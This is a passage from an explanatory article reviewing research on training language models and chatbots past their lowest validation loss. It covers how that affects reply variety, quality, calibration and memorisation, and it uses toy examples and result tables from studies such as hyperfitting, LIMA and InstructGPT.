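| let me pay for it. | ok. here you are. | cash credit card or debit card? |
| what made you think that? | i like it a lot. | i love that shirt on you. |
| thirty u.s. dollars and it's only been used for six months. | that's fine. | i see. is it a long time to come to the station? |
| so you must have had a busy and enjoyable day yesterday. | yes i am. i really enjoyed it. | yes. i am very sorry i can t make it. |
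| where do they go? | they're on the bottom floor. | i have no idea. |

Of the 32 early replies, 12 have three words or fewer, compared with six of the later ones. This supports Csáky's impression that overfitting makes a model use stock phrases less. Some of the later replies also suit the message well, such as a request that Mr. Watson spell his name.

Other replies are specific but wrong. When a traveller says they have three bags and a suitcase to check in, the early reply is "ok. i will take one." The later one is "what's this? essential oil? wow! this is a small bag." The second reply would score higher on a measure of variety, but a user might well prefer the first. Csaky and colleagues noted that overfitted models were sometimes too specific and irrelevant.

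Even these messages may not have been entirely new to the model, because checking for identical messages does not remove near-duplicates. In one example, someone praises educational television, and both versions of the model reply "i agree. people often criticize tv for showing too much sex and violence." The reply is long and fluent, and the model repeated it word for word at two points in training, so it looks like a line memorised from a similar conversation. This also suggests that the model had already memorised some text by the point of lowest validation loss.

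### A weaker source of support

Csaky and colleagues wrote that their results agreed with earlier findings that replies are better after overfitting. They cited Csáky's student study and *A Dual Encoder Sequence to Sequence Model for Open-Domain Dialogue Modeling* (Sharath, Tandon and Bauer, 2017). The second paper supports this claim much less than the citation implies.

Sharath, Tandon and Bauer trained three recurrent networks on about 240,000 examples from the Cornell corpus. Training loss kept falling, while validation loss eventually rose. They reported that models saved at the lowest validation loss gave no better results than later versions, and concluded that cross-entropy is poorly suited to dialogue. This does not show that further training helped, because the earlier and later versions may have been equally bad.

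Their only other observation about longer training was that replies tended to get shorter with more epochs, which they attributed to the small size of the corpus. On DailyDialog, a smaller corpus, replies got longer. The two studies used different networks and different data, so it isn't clear why reply length moved in opposite directions.

They did not report scores for the same model at different stages of training or label the replies they printed by stage. Those replies were often generic. One network answered message after message by repeating "i am sorry" several times, and another said "i do not know" to three of the messages about love.

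### No one asked human judges

None of these studies included a human comparison of an overfitted chatbot with an earlier version of itself. Csaky and colleagues left this for future work, and no such comparison appears to have been published for dialogue models trained from scratch. To test this convincingly, researchers would remove near-duplicates from all parts of the data, then have judges rate replies from both versions for relevance and interest without knowing which version produced each reply.

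The closest evidence from human judges comes from Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuned transformer, which was also trained on DailyDialog. Its settings probably helped it memorise its training replies. It gave more varied replies than the standard model, but judges did not prefer them. Khayrallah and Sedoc changed several settings and did not compare stages of training, so this is only a hint that people might not notice the gain in variety.

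Later tests on pretrained models found that answers improved when training continued past the lowest validation loss, though several relied on automatic judges. In *LIMA* (2023), ChatGPT rated a fine-tuned model's answers higher as the model's perplexity on held-out text rose. The model in *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) had its lowest loss at epoch 2, when it won 16.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, but it won 29.77% at epoch 11. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that accuracy on reasoning problems, whose answers can be checked without a judge, also rose as validation loss worsened.

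## Does overfitting also improve the text of pretrained language models?

Overfitting can improve the text of pretrained language models, at least when they write long passages with greedy decoding. Human judges preferred such passages after overfitting, and the studies of small chatbots lacked this kind of evidence. Overfitting mainly stopped the passages from repeating themselves. Repetition is a different fault from answering many messages with "I don't know".

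### Training on 2,000 extracts until the loss is near zero

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took pretrained language models and trained each one further on 2,000 random 256-token extracts from a collection of fiction. Training ran for 20 passes through the extracts, until the training loss was close to zero. A small learning rate limited each update, so that the models would keep most of what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers call this process hyperfitting. It uses the ordinary likelihood loss, so nothing in the objective rewards variety.

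The validation loss never fell during hyperfitting, so early stopping would have kept each model as it was before this extra training.

To test the models, Carlsson and colleagues took 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 224, or the next 96 in a shorter version of the test. Freelance judges then saw the model's continuation beside the real one and chose the better one or rated them equal. Three judges compared each pair, and the study collected over 20,000 judgements.

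The table shows how often the longer continuations won or tied against the real text. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that wrote exactly as well as people would score above 50%.

| Model | Ordinary, greedy decoding | Ordinary, nucleus sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
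| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | – | 52.4% |

With greedy decoding, hyperfitting improved every model by a wide margin. After hyperfitting, TinyLlama performed as well as an ordinary Llama model with over 60 times as many parameters.

The advantage over nucleus sampling is smaller. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it is 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance, since each figure is based on about 900 judgements of 300 passages. On the shorter continuations, of 96 tokens, the two middle-sized models showed no advantage. Hyperfitted DeepSeek scored 49.4% and hyperfitted Llama 50.1%, while nucleus sampling from the ordinary models scored 50.0% and 50.5%. So at this length, sampling from these two models works as well as hyperfitting them, and most chatbot replies are shorter than 96 tokens.

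Hyperfitting raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's perplexity on the same 300 passages from 13.1 to 103. The average probability of its top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%, and was just as high when the real text continued with a different token. In a news passage that mentions Manchester City, the ordinary model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21% after the word "Manchester". The hyperfitted model gave them 93% and 2%, which raises the loss on "City" from 1.56 to 3.91. Greedy decoding would pick "United" with either model.

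### Was the model reciting its training text?

Copied test conversations had inflated the scores of the small chatbots, so the same suspicion arises here. Carlsson and colleagues checked it by blocking recitation. Whenever the last five tokens a model had written matched a sequence in the training extracts, their program ruled out the token that would have continued the match, as soon as the current word was complete. Scores on the longer continuations hardly moved:

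| Model | Hyperfitted | Hyperfitted, recitation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek | 45.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.9% | 41.2% |

The models rarely recited training text, even without the block. Fewer than 2% of texts shared more than ten tokens in a row with the training extracts, although the longest shared stretch was 40 tokens. The judges also compared whole passages for quality, so copying a line from an unrelated story would not have helped a model.

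The next experiment changed only the order of the extracts. The researchers hyperfitted the 8-billion-parameter Llama model again after swapping two of the 2,000 extracts, and once more after shuffling them all. Any two of the resulting models had different most probable next tokens in roughly 30% of cases. The content of the extracts therefore does not fully determine which words become most probable. Nobody rated the text of the reshuffled models, so we don't know how much quality varies between training runs.

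That gap matters for the experiment on different kinds of training text. Judges rated versions of the same Llama model trained on fiction, Wikipedia or BBC News, and the results differed widely.

| Training extracts | Fiction passages | Wikipedia passages | News passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 21.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Fiction | 41.0% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 40.7% |
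| Wikipedia | 55.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 50.9% |
| BBC News | 59.3% | 77.2% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

The news version did best on all three kinds of passage. Matching the training text to the test did not consistently help, since the Wikipedia version did slightly better on fiction than on Wikipedia. Carlsson and colleagues could not explain the pattern. Some of it may be due to chance, given how much just the order of the extracts changes a model's predictions.

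An 8-billion-parameter model won or tied against real Wikipedia text 77% of the time, which should also raise doubts about what the judges were measuring. They chose the continuation they preferred, and confidently stated falsehoods can read well. In one published sample, a hyperfitted Llama model wrote that Delaware completed the ratification of the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution in December 1805. The states had ratified it in 1804, the year given in the ordinary model's continuation.

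Very few extracts were enough to reduce repetition. Carlsson and colleagues trained TinyLlama on smaller and smaller sets while keeping the number of updates at 5,000, which means about 2,500 passes through a set of 16. With that set, distinct tokens still made up over half of a continuation, compared with a quarter for the ordinary model. The improvement shrank sharply only at eight extracts, when every update used the same eight. The experiment measured only type-token ratio (TTR) and used no human judges.

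Hyperfitting also seemed to work on an image model that fills in a picture piece by piece. The model had tended to repeat patterns, much as the language models repeated sentences. After hyperfitting on 2,000 small photographs, it produced more recognisable objects, though the researchers judged this only by looking at the images.

Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, have since reproduced the main effect. They trained TinyLlama for 260 passes instead of 20 and measured 30 sequences of 256 tokens. TTR rose from 0.40 to 0.68, and the share of repeated word pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.14. They found that lowering the ordinary model's temperature did not have the same effect, because hyperfitting changes which tokens rank highest. These figures support the claim about repetition but don't measure human preference.

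### Loops and generic replies are different faults

In one sample from TinyLlama, hyperfitting stopped the model from repeating itself. The prompt describes a man remembering a family holiday in Jamaica. With greedy decoding, the ordinary model continued with "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" and repeated that sentence until the text ended. The hyperfitted model described a ring, a wedding and a conversation about dinner.

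The repeated sentence is not generic, because it is specific to this story and would make no sense as an answer to most messages. The generic reply "I don't know" contains no loop, and even a ten-token reply has little room for one.

Carlsson and colleagues also measured variety across passages, where there was little room for improvement. They used Self-BLEU to compare each continuation with the most similar continuation of any other passage, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower scores mean more variety. The average was 0.9 for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.0 after hyperfitting. For DeepSeek it fell from 2.4 to 1.4. Over the same training, the Llama model's TTR in the longer test rose from 34.5% to 62.6%, compared with 73.8% for human text. Almost all of the measured gain in variety was therefore within each text.

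The models also had little chance to be generic in this test, because the first 32 tokens of a news report usually establish the subject, names and style of what follows. A message such as "What are you doing?" leaves almost everything about the reply open. A fair test of the generic-reply problem, which Carlsson and colleagues did not run, would send a hyperfitted model hundreds of short everyday messages and count how often it gave the same answer.

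Hyperfitting may well reduce variety across samples, because random draws will often agree when a model puts three-quarters of its probability on one token at an average step. The researchers expected that sampling from a hyperfitted model could produce nearly the same text every time, but they did not measure this because they used only greedy decoding with their hyperfitted models.

Models already trained to chat have less to gain from hyperfitting. In the longer test, DeepSeek's chat version had a TTR of 56.2% before hyperfitting, compared with 32.2% for the version trained only to predict text. Hyperfitting raised the chat version's TTR to 63.3%, but no one judged whether its writing improved.

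Hyperfitting therefore supports Csáky's observation about film chatbots only indirectly, because that observation concerned variety across messages, which hardly changed in the hyperfitted models.

### Two early assistants

Developers of assistants had noticed a few years earlier that a model could improve while its validation loss got worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage was ordinary likelihood training on about 13,000 prompts with answers to imitate. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 because further epochs improved both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

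This observation is valuable because it draws on human ratings of the same model at different stages of training. The data were also cleaner than DailyDialog. The developers removed prompts that shared a long opening and kept each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so plain copying is a less likely explanation. However, the paper reports the finding in one sentence, without figures, and doesn't say how large the improvement was, when it stopped or whether the answers became more varied.

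*LIMA* describes an assistant with 65 billion parameters, trained on only 1,000 examples for up to 15 epochs. The developers measured perplexity on 2,000 held-out posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Perplexity and helpfulness rose together, and *LIMA* reports similar trends for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and for other mixtures of training data. The developers therefore chose versions from between the 5th and 10th epochs by reading answers to 50 prompts rather than by perplexity.

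Human judges found the finished LIMA's answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. But they were comparing LIMA with other assistants, so their ratings can't show that it was better after eight epochs than after two. The evidence on that point comes from ChatGPT's grades. The developers found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as people agreed with one another, but they did not report the same check for ChatGPT. The perplexity figures are also limited, because only 400 of the 1,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange. The rest included how-to guides, stories and answers the researchers had written in a uniform style. A model learning this style might predict Stack Exchange posts less well without overfitting in any harmful sense.

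### Is it better to repeat examples or add new ones?

More recent studies have deliberately varied the number of epochs. The most favourable result comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which fine-tuned models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Every model in the comparison received 51,200 updates of one example each. Some were trained once on 51,200 solutions, and others many times on a few hundred. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

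| Epochs × solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The gains stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions. After that, Olmo's accuracy stayed level and the two Qwen models became less accurate. The smallest model lost about four-fifths of its gain.

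Part of the improvement came from models learning to finish their solutions, which has little to do with better reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet Olmo scored 11.5% after a single epoch because it seldom reached an answer. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their solutions within the limit of 30,000 tokens, whereas models trained for 32 epochs finished 89%. Repetition also helped when the training solutions were wrong. After 16 epochs, a model trained on incorrect solutions scored 40.0% on one of the mathematics competitions, and a model trained on correct ones scored 37.3%. The researchers suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model already had. Chatbots that often reply "I don't know" don't have the same difficulty finishing their answers.

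In a less encouraging study from the company Baseten, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of each of four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, and by eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But GPT-5.5 judged the models' work at eight epochs to be as good as at two, or better.

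Those scores may overstate the benefit of the longer training. The researchers produced the examples by revising each answer until it passed the same kind of evaluation they later used for testing. A model that imitates such examples more closely will tend to score higher, whether or not a customer would notice an improvement.

Meanwhile the models became worse at following instructions unrelated to their task. On IFEval, a test of general instruction-following, one model trained on customer support started at about 0.78 and fell to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. The drop was steep only for tasks that involved many instructions, and IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of all cases. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend stopping at around two epochs and adding new examples instead of repeating old ones.

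Their case for new examples is weaker than their case against long training. Replacing repeated examples with fresh ones lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But the same study found that validation loss could double without any fall in judged quality, so a lower loss does not show that fresh examples improved the models' output. They tested these models on only 50 examples per task, and the scores were too noisy to show whether the output improved.

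Another result helps to reconcile these findings with the research on Meena, where lower perplexity went with better replies. O'Neill and colleagues compared models that had all trained for one epoch but with different learning rates and batch sizes. Among these models, lower validation loss went with higher judged quality, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by lowest loss gave the same order as ranking them by highest quality. Validation loss can therefore be a sound way to choose between training runs of the same length but a poor way to decide how long to train.

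Coding results give slight evidence for stopping early. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) studies coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem succeeds. On the HumanEval+ test, validation loss was lowest at the second epoch, when coverage over 100 attempts was also highest. Coverage was 95.7% after one epoch, 96.3% after two and 95.5% after three. On a second test, it was 88.4% after one and two epochs and 87.2% after three. These differences are tiny, and three epochs are too few to show what dozens would do.

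The results for reasoning models suggest the opposite. Olmo solved 40.1% of problems in at least one of several attempts after one epoch of training, and 73.7% after 32 epochs. However, most attempts after one epoch never reached an answer, so the increase could have come from more attempts finishing rather than from greater variety among them. Coverage depends on both the quality of the attempts and how much they differ, and neither set of figures separates the two.

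## Why would overfitting make replies more varied, and what does it cost?

Overfitting can make a chatbot's replies more varied because it changes which reply ranks first. If a different specific reply outranks "I don't know" for each message, greedy decoding will answer each message differently, even though the model has become worse at predicting what people say. The main drawback is that the model puts nearly all its probability on that one reply, which leaves few alternatives if someone asks again, and the probability is just as high when the reply is wrong.

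### The toy corpus after overfitting

In the toy corpus, 10% of people answered "What are you doing?" with "I don't know", and 2% gave each of the 45 specific replies. But most messages in real dialogue data have only one recorded reply, so suppose the network sees only "I'm cooking". After enough training on that pair, it might give "I'm cooking" a probability of 90% and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 45 replies, at about 0.22% each.

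New answers to the question would still follow the human shares, so only 2% of them would be "I'm cooking". The overfitted model's average loss on new answers is therefore

0.02 × −log(0.9) + 0.98 × −log(0.00222) = 5.99 nats

| | Model that matches the human shares | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "I don't know" | 10% | 0.22% |
| Probability of "I'm cooking" | 2% | 90% |
| Loss on new answers | 3.75 | 5.99 |
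| Perplexity per reply | 43 | 399 |
| Greedy reply | "I don't know" | "I'm cooking" |
| Entropy of the model's replies | 3.75 | 0.71 |
| Different replies expected in 16 random samples | 13.2 | 2.6 |

The overfitted model has a much higher loss than a model that gives all 46 replies equal probability (3.83). But a user who sees only the greedy reply still gets a sensible, specific answer.

The same can happen in the larger corpus of 100 messages. A model that matches the human shares gives the greedy reply "I don't know" to every message. If the network instead memorises the one reply recorded for each message, about ten of its greedy replies will be "I don't know", the same share as among people, and the other 90 or so will be specific and all different. The reply recorded for each message was a matter of chance, but the network repeats it every time.

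The number of different replies across messages therefore rises from one to about 91, while variety across samples falls sharply. But this calculation covers only messages in the training data. For a new message, something the network learned from other messages has to generalise.

### What carries over to new messages?

The network might use memorised pairs like a database, answering a new message with the reply to a similar one. This is the natural explanation for the small chatbots, because many DailyDialog test messages also occur in the training data. It would also explain replies that are specific but don't quite fit the message. In one exchange that Csaky and colleagues published, someone looking for a home hears that the south district has the nicest environment. The model replied "what about the kitchen?" both at its lowest validation loss and after overfitting, and so did a second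 model trained on filtered data. That reply suits many conversations about homes, but it doesn't answer this message.

Retrieval explains hyperfitted language models less well. Carlsson and colleagues note that their Llama model confidently predicted "United" after "Manchester", although neither word appeared in the fiction extracts used for hyperfitting. The association must come from pretraining. Simple retrieval also wouldn't explain why blocking recitation hardly affected quality, or why reordering the same extracts changed many of the model's top predictions.

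Overfitting sharpens the predictions, as a lower temperature does, but the toy corpus shows that sharpening alone can't explain the more varied replies. Lowering the temperature of the model that matches the human shares to about 0.27 reduces its entropy to 0.71 nats, the same as the overfitted model's, but this gives "I don't know" a probability of 90%. The overfitted model's greedy replies are different.

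Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training a model to a low loss makes it rank good tokens first, an effect they call top-rank encouragement. The loss at each step depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. If the correct token has a probability of 20%, up to three other tokens can rank above it, but at 90% none can. After training to near-zero loss, the model's top-ranked token is therefore the one a person wrote at almost every step of the training text. They hypothesise that the model then does something similar on new text, drawing on what it learned in pretraining.

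This would explain how a model can write good text despite poor perplexity, but Carlsson and colleagues did not test it directly and leave open why the improvement carries over. If the hypothesis is right, small chatbots trained on film dialogue should benefit less, because they have no pretraining to draw on when a message is unfamiliar.

### Equal confidence, different first choices

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li and colleagues tested the sharpening explanation on TinyLlama. Hyperfitting lowered the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions from 2.083 to 0.862 nats. They lowered the ordinary model's temperature to about 0.59, which brought its entropy to a similar 0.875 nats. In 30 texts from each version, the type-token ratio (TTR) was 0.397 for the ordinary model at this temperature and 0.684 for the hyperfitted model.

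Lowering the temperature could not have worked, because it doesn't change which token ranks first. The tiny drop in TTR from the usual 0.400 is probably due to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Hyperfitting did change the ranking, as overfitting does in the toy corpus. The hyperfitted model's first choice differed from the ordinary model's in 43% of cases.

The researchers also checked how the ordinary model had ranked the tokens that the hyperfitted model chose. Of 256 choices, 60.9% had ranked first, 26.2% had ranked second to tenth, and 12.9% had ranked below tenth, some of them below 200th. The last group is only about 33 tokens, so its share is uncertain. In another check, on human-written text, between 6% and 13% of the hyperfitted model's first choices had ranked below tenth, and only a small fraction of these avoided repetition. Many of the tokens promoted from ranks two to ten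 were near-synonyms or variations in style.

The appendices repeat the comparison on three other models. Here "ordinary" means the original model with its temperature lowered to match the hyperfitted model's entropy.

| Model | TTR, ordinary | TTR, hyperfitted | Repeated word pairs, ordinary | Repeated word pairs, hyperfitted | First choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 0.397 | 0.684 | 60.4% | 14.0% | 43.0% |
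| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.310 | 0.434 | 66.2% | 65.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.287 | 0.610 | 70.5% | 24.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.330 | 0.626 | 64.5% | 23.5% | 39.9% |

The ranking changed in all four models, but Qwen, which changed its first choice most often, still repeated nearly as many word pairs as before. Greedy decoding can't produce different text unless the ranking changes, but a changed ranking doesn't guarantee less repetition, because the new first choices also have to be good ones. Li and colleagues tested two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but compared only different ways of hyperfitting them, without the temperature control.

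These figures don't measure whether the promoted tokens made the text better, so the researchers also used MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated texts resemble human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hyperfitted models scored above 0.8 in most tests, but the Llama model scored only 0.270 after hyperfitting on fiction. Its TTR was 0.651, so text can have varied wording without closely resembling human writing.

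### A fixed list of favourite words is not enough

Hyperfitting might have taught the model to favour certain tokens regardless of context. To test this, Li and colleagues found the 500 tokens whose average rank had risen most, calculated the average increase in their scores, and added a fraction of that increase to the ordinary model's scores at every step. If hyperfitting worked by creating a general preference for these tokens, the adjusted model should have become less repetitive.

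The output became more repetitive. With half the average increase added, TTR fell from 0.449 to 0.215 and repeated word pairs rose from 58.8% to 70.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that a token rises in rank only where the context suits it. The result is strong evidence against this particular list of 500 tokens, but the test used only 20 texts per setting and did not try lowering the scores of tokens that had fallen in rank. They also describe adding even a hundredth of the average increase as harmful, but TTR fell only from 0.449 to 0.409 at that setting, which could easily be chance.

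The largest change inside TinyLlama was in its last layer. The model passes its internal state through 22 layers before scoring the possible next tokens. Li and colleagues found that the distance between the hyperfitted and ordinary models' states was 22.0 after layer 21 and 81.6 after layer 22. Hyperfitting also made the states after the last layer vary in more directions, which may help the model separate rare tokens from common ones.

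A large change in the last layer doesn't prove that this layer causes the effect, so the researchers also trained only the last five layers, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. In TinyLlama, TTR rose from 0.400 to 0.469, close to the 0.508 reached with LoRA in every layer but far below the 0.684 of full hyperfitting. The late layers of that model can therefore produce part of the effect by themselves. In Qwen, training only the last five layers worked better than full hyperfitting, with a TTR of 0.591 and 21.3% repeated word pairs.

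TTR nearly doubled within 20 epochs and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140. Training continued to epoch 260, but lowering the loss further after the peak did not add variety. Near-zero loss may therefore not be what makes replies more varied.

### Wrong, recited and overconfident replies

A generic reply is safe even when the model has misjudged the message. In the larger toy corpus, 10% of people answer any message with "I don't know", so that reply always fits, whereas "I'm cooking" fits only one of the 100 messages. If an overfitted model confuses that message with another, its reply will be irrelevant. This is probably why the overfitted DailyDialog model answered a traveller checking in luggage with a remark about essential oil.

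Overfitting also risks making a model recite its training data. Carlsson and colleagues found that long copied passages were rare in hyperfitted models, but short ones became more common. The share of continuations that repeated more than five consecutive tokens from the training extracts rose from 17% to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 18% to 60% for TinyLlama. Most of these matches are probably common phrases, since 38% of the ordinary Llama model's fiction continuations also contained one. But six matching tokens, which hardly matter in a long passage, would make up most of a ten-token chatbot reply.

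Overfitted models also lose calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the toy corpus, the overfitted model assigns 90% probability to a reply that only 2% of people would give. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer competition maths problems without showing its working. Over four epochs the model became steadily more confident in its greedy answers, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. Such probabilities would mislead anyone who uses them to decide when the model should ask for help.

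The models may also lose some general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hyperfitting lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 65.4% to 58.9% when the prompt contained no worked examples. DeepSeek's accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 44.5%.

Accuracy on familiar problems can hide such losses. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a Llama model trained on maths solutions. The version trained for three epochs solved 75.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the version trained for ten epochs solved 76.4%. But the ten-epoch version's perplexity on the reference solutions was more than four times as high.

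Their explanation is much like the toy corpus example. A maths problem has one correct answer but many valid solutions, and the reference shows only one. A model that has memorised one solution gives the others little probability, so its perplexity rises when the reference uses a different one, even if the model's answer is right.

The later version did worse on less familiar tests, averaging 58.1% accuracy across six of them, compared with 60.2% for the earlier version. It also did worse on GSM8K when the researchers added a harmless opening such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together", averaging 72.4% compared with 74.1%. These losses are modest, but they suggest that the model had come to depend partly on prompts that look like its training data.

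### Better first attempts, fewer alternatives

The clearest drawback of long fine-tuning appears when a model makes many attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues measured how often at least one attempt was correct.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
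| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single attempts became more accurate with every epoch while the figures in the other columns fell, so the model's chances of success must have become concentrated in fewer problems.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each attempt two problems. The first is certain of both its answers, but only one is right, so it scores 50% however many attempts it makes. The second gives the correct answer to each problem a probability of only 10%, so it scores 10% with one attempt. With seven or more attempts it beats the first model, and with 16 it reaches about 81%. Being unsure is useful when something else, such as a proof-checking program, can pick out the correct attempt.

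Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of variety directly in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on maths problems for ten epochs and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at different stages of training. As training went on, the solutions contained fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic steps, and became more similar in meaning. The model came to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

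The effect varies in strength. When Dang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on a broad collection of reasoning problems for five epochs, variety fell, but the chance of at least one correct attempt kept rising, though more slowly. Raising the temperature is only a partial remedy. In Ruan and colleagues' tests at temperatures from 1 to 2, the version trained for ten epochs still gained less from repeated attempts than the one trained for three.

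Counting words may miss this kind of narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares language models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. For 16 outputs to the same prompt, the Vendi score, which estimates how many different meanings the outputs contain, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while a measure of varied wording stayed level or rose. The paper compares stages of training, not numbers of epochs, so it can't show that overfitting caused the drop.

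Fine-tuning can narrow a model's output even without an extreme number of epochs. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm the effect across several families of models and suggest that it occurs because the model neglects rare patterns in the new data and forgets some of the variety it learned in pretraining. In the toy corpus, the overfitted model neglects 98% of the answers people give.

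Their remedy, a loss called TOFU, makes smaller updates for tokens the model already predicts well. At one typical setting, a correct token with a probability of 90% gets about 3% of the usual update, while one with a probability of 20% gets slightly more than usual. TOFU also uses a temperature setting during training to discourage overconfidence. They report more varied output of similar quality. Ruan and colleagues tested a simpler weight, equal to one minus the probability the model already gives the correct token. After ten epochs, accuracy on the less familiar tests was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and perplexity was less than half as high.

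### When is the later version still worth using?

A version of the model saved later in training makes most sense when users will see one greedy answer and their messages resemble the training data. Ruan and colleagues compared versions saved after each epoch. Validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2, and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The later version scored higher than the earlier one on familiar kinds of problem (53.0% against 51.7%) but lower on unfamiliar kinds (67.9% against 70.6%). Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the version with the highest accuracy among those with reasonable perplexity.

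No automatic score can replace accuracy for a chatbot, so a developer would need people to compare replies from the earlier and later versions. If people prefer the later version's replies, its higher validation loss is not a good reason to reject it. The earlier version is the safer choice if the chatbot will offer several alternatives, if its probabilities matter, or if the training conversations contain private information.

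Developers may not have to choose between an early and a late version of a model, because they can average the two versions' weights. Dang and colleagues found that the averaged model did better than the late version on single attempts and better than the early version on many attempts. Ruan and colleagues averaged their versions from epochs 3 and 10 and got 78.5% accuracy on GSM8K and an average of 61.4% on the less familiar tests, both higher than either version alone.

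The toy corpus suggests how this could help a chatbot. Averaging the probabilities of its two models gives "I'm cooking" 46% and "I don't know" about 5%. The greedy reply is still specific, the entropy recovers from 0.71 to 2.71 nats, and the loss on new answers falls from 5.99 to 4.27. But averaging weights is not the same as averaging probabilities, and both studies tested maths problems, not conversation.

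## Do assistants trained on human preferences still give similar replies, and for the same reason?

Today's assistants often give nearly the same answer when someone repeats a question, and assistants from different companies tend to give similar answers, though they no longer reply to most messages with the same empty phrase. The cause is partly different. Early chatbots repeated themselves mainly because decoding picked the most probable reply from a varied distribution. In assistants, training has narrowed the distribution itself, so even random samples are similar.

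### How developers train an assistant

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, have published versions from every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes the stages for a model with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining used 6 trillion tokens of text. Likelihood training then used about 2.2 million example answers, many of them written by GPT models. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) used about 260,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts rewarded answers that a program could check. Other developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices and then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores more highly.

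Assistants' answers are also long. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) found that they averaged 2,337 characters, compared with 585 for people answering the same prompts. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of reward models, found that these models favour wordy and confident answers, so preference training probably contributes to the length and discourages a bare "I don't know".

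### Asking the same question again

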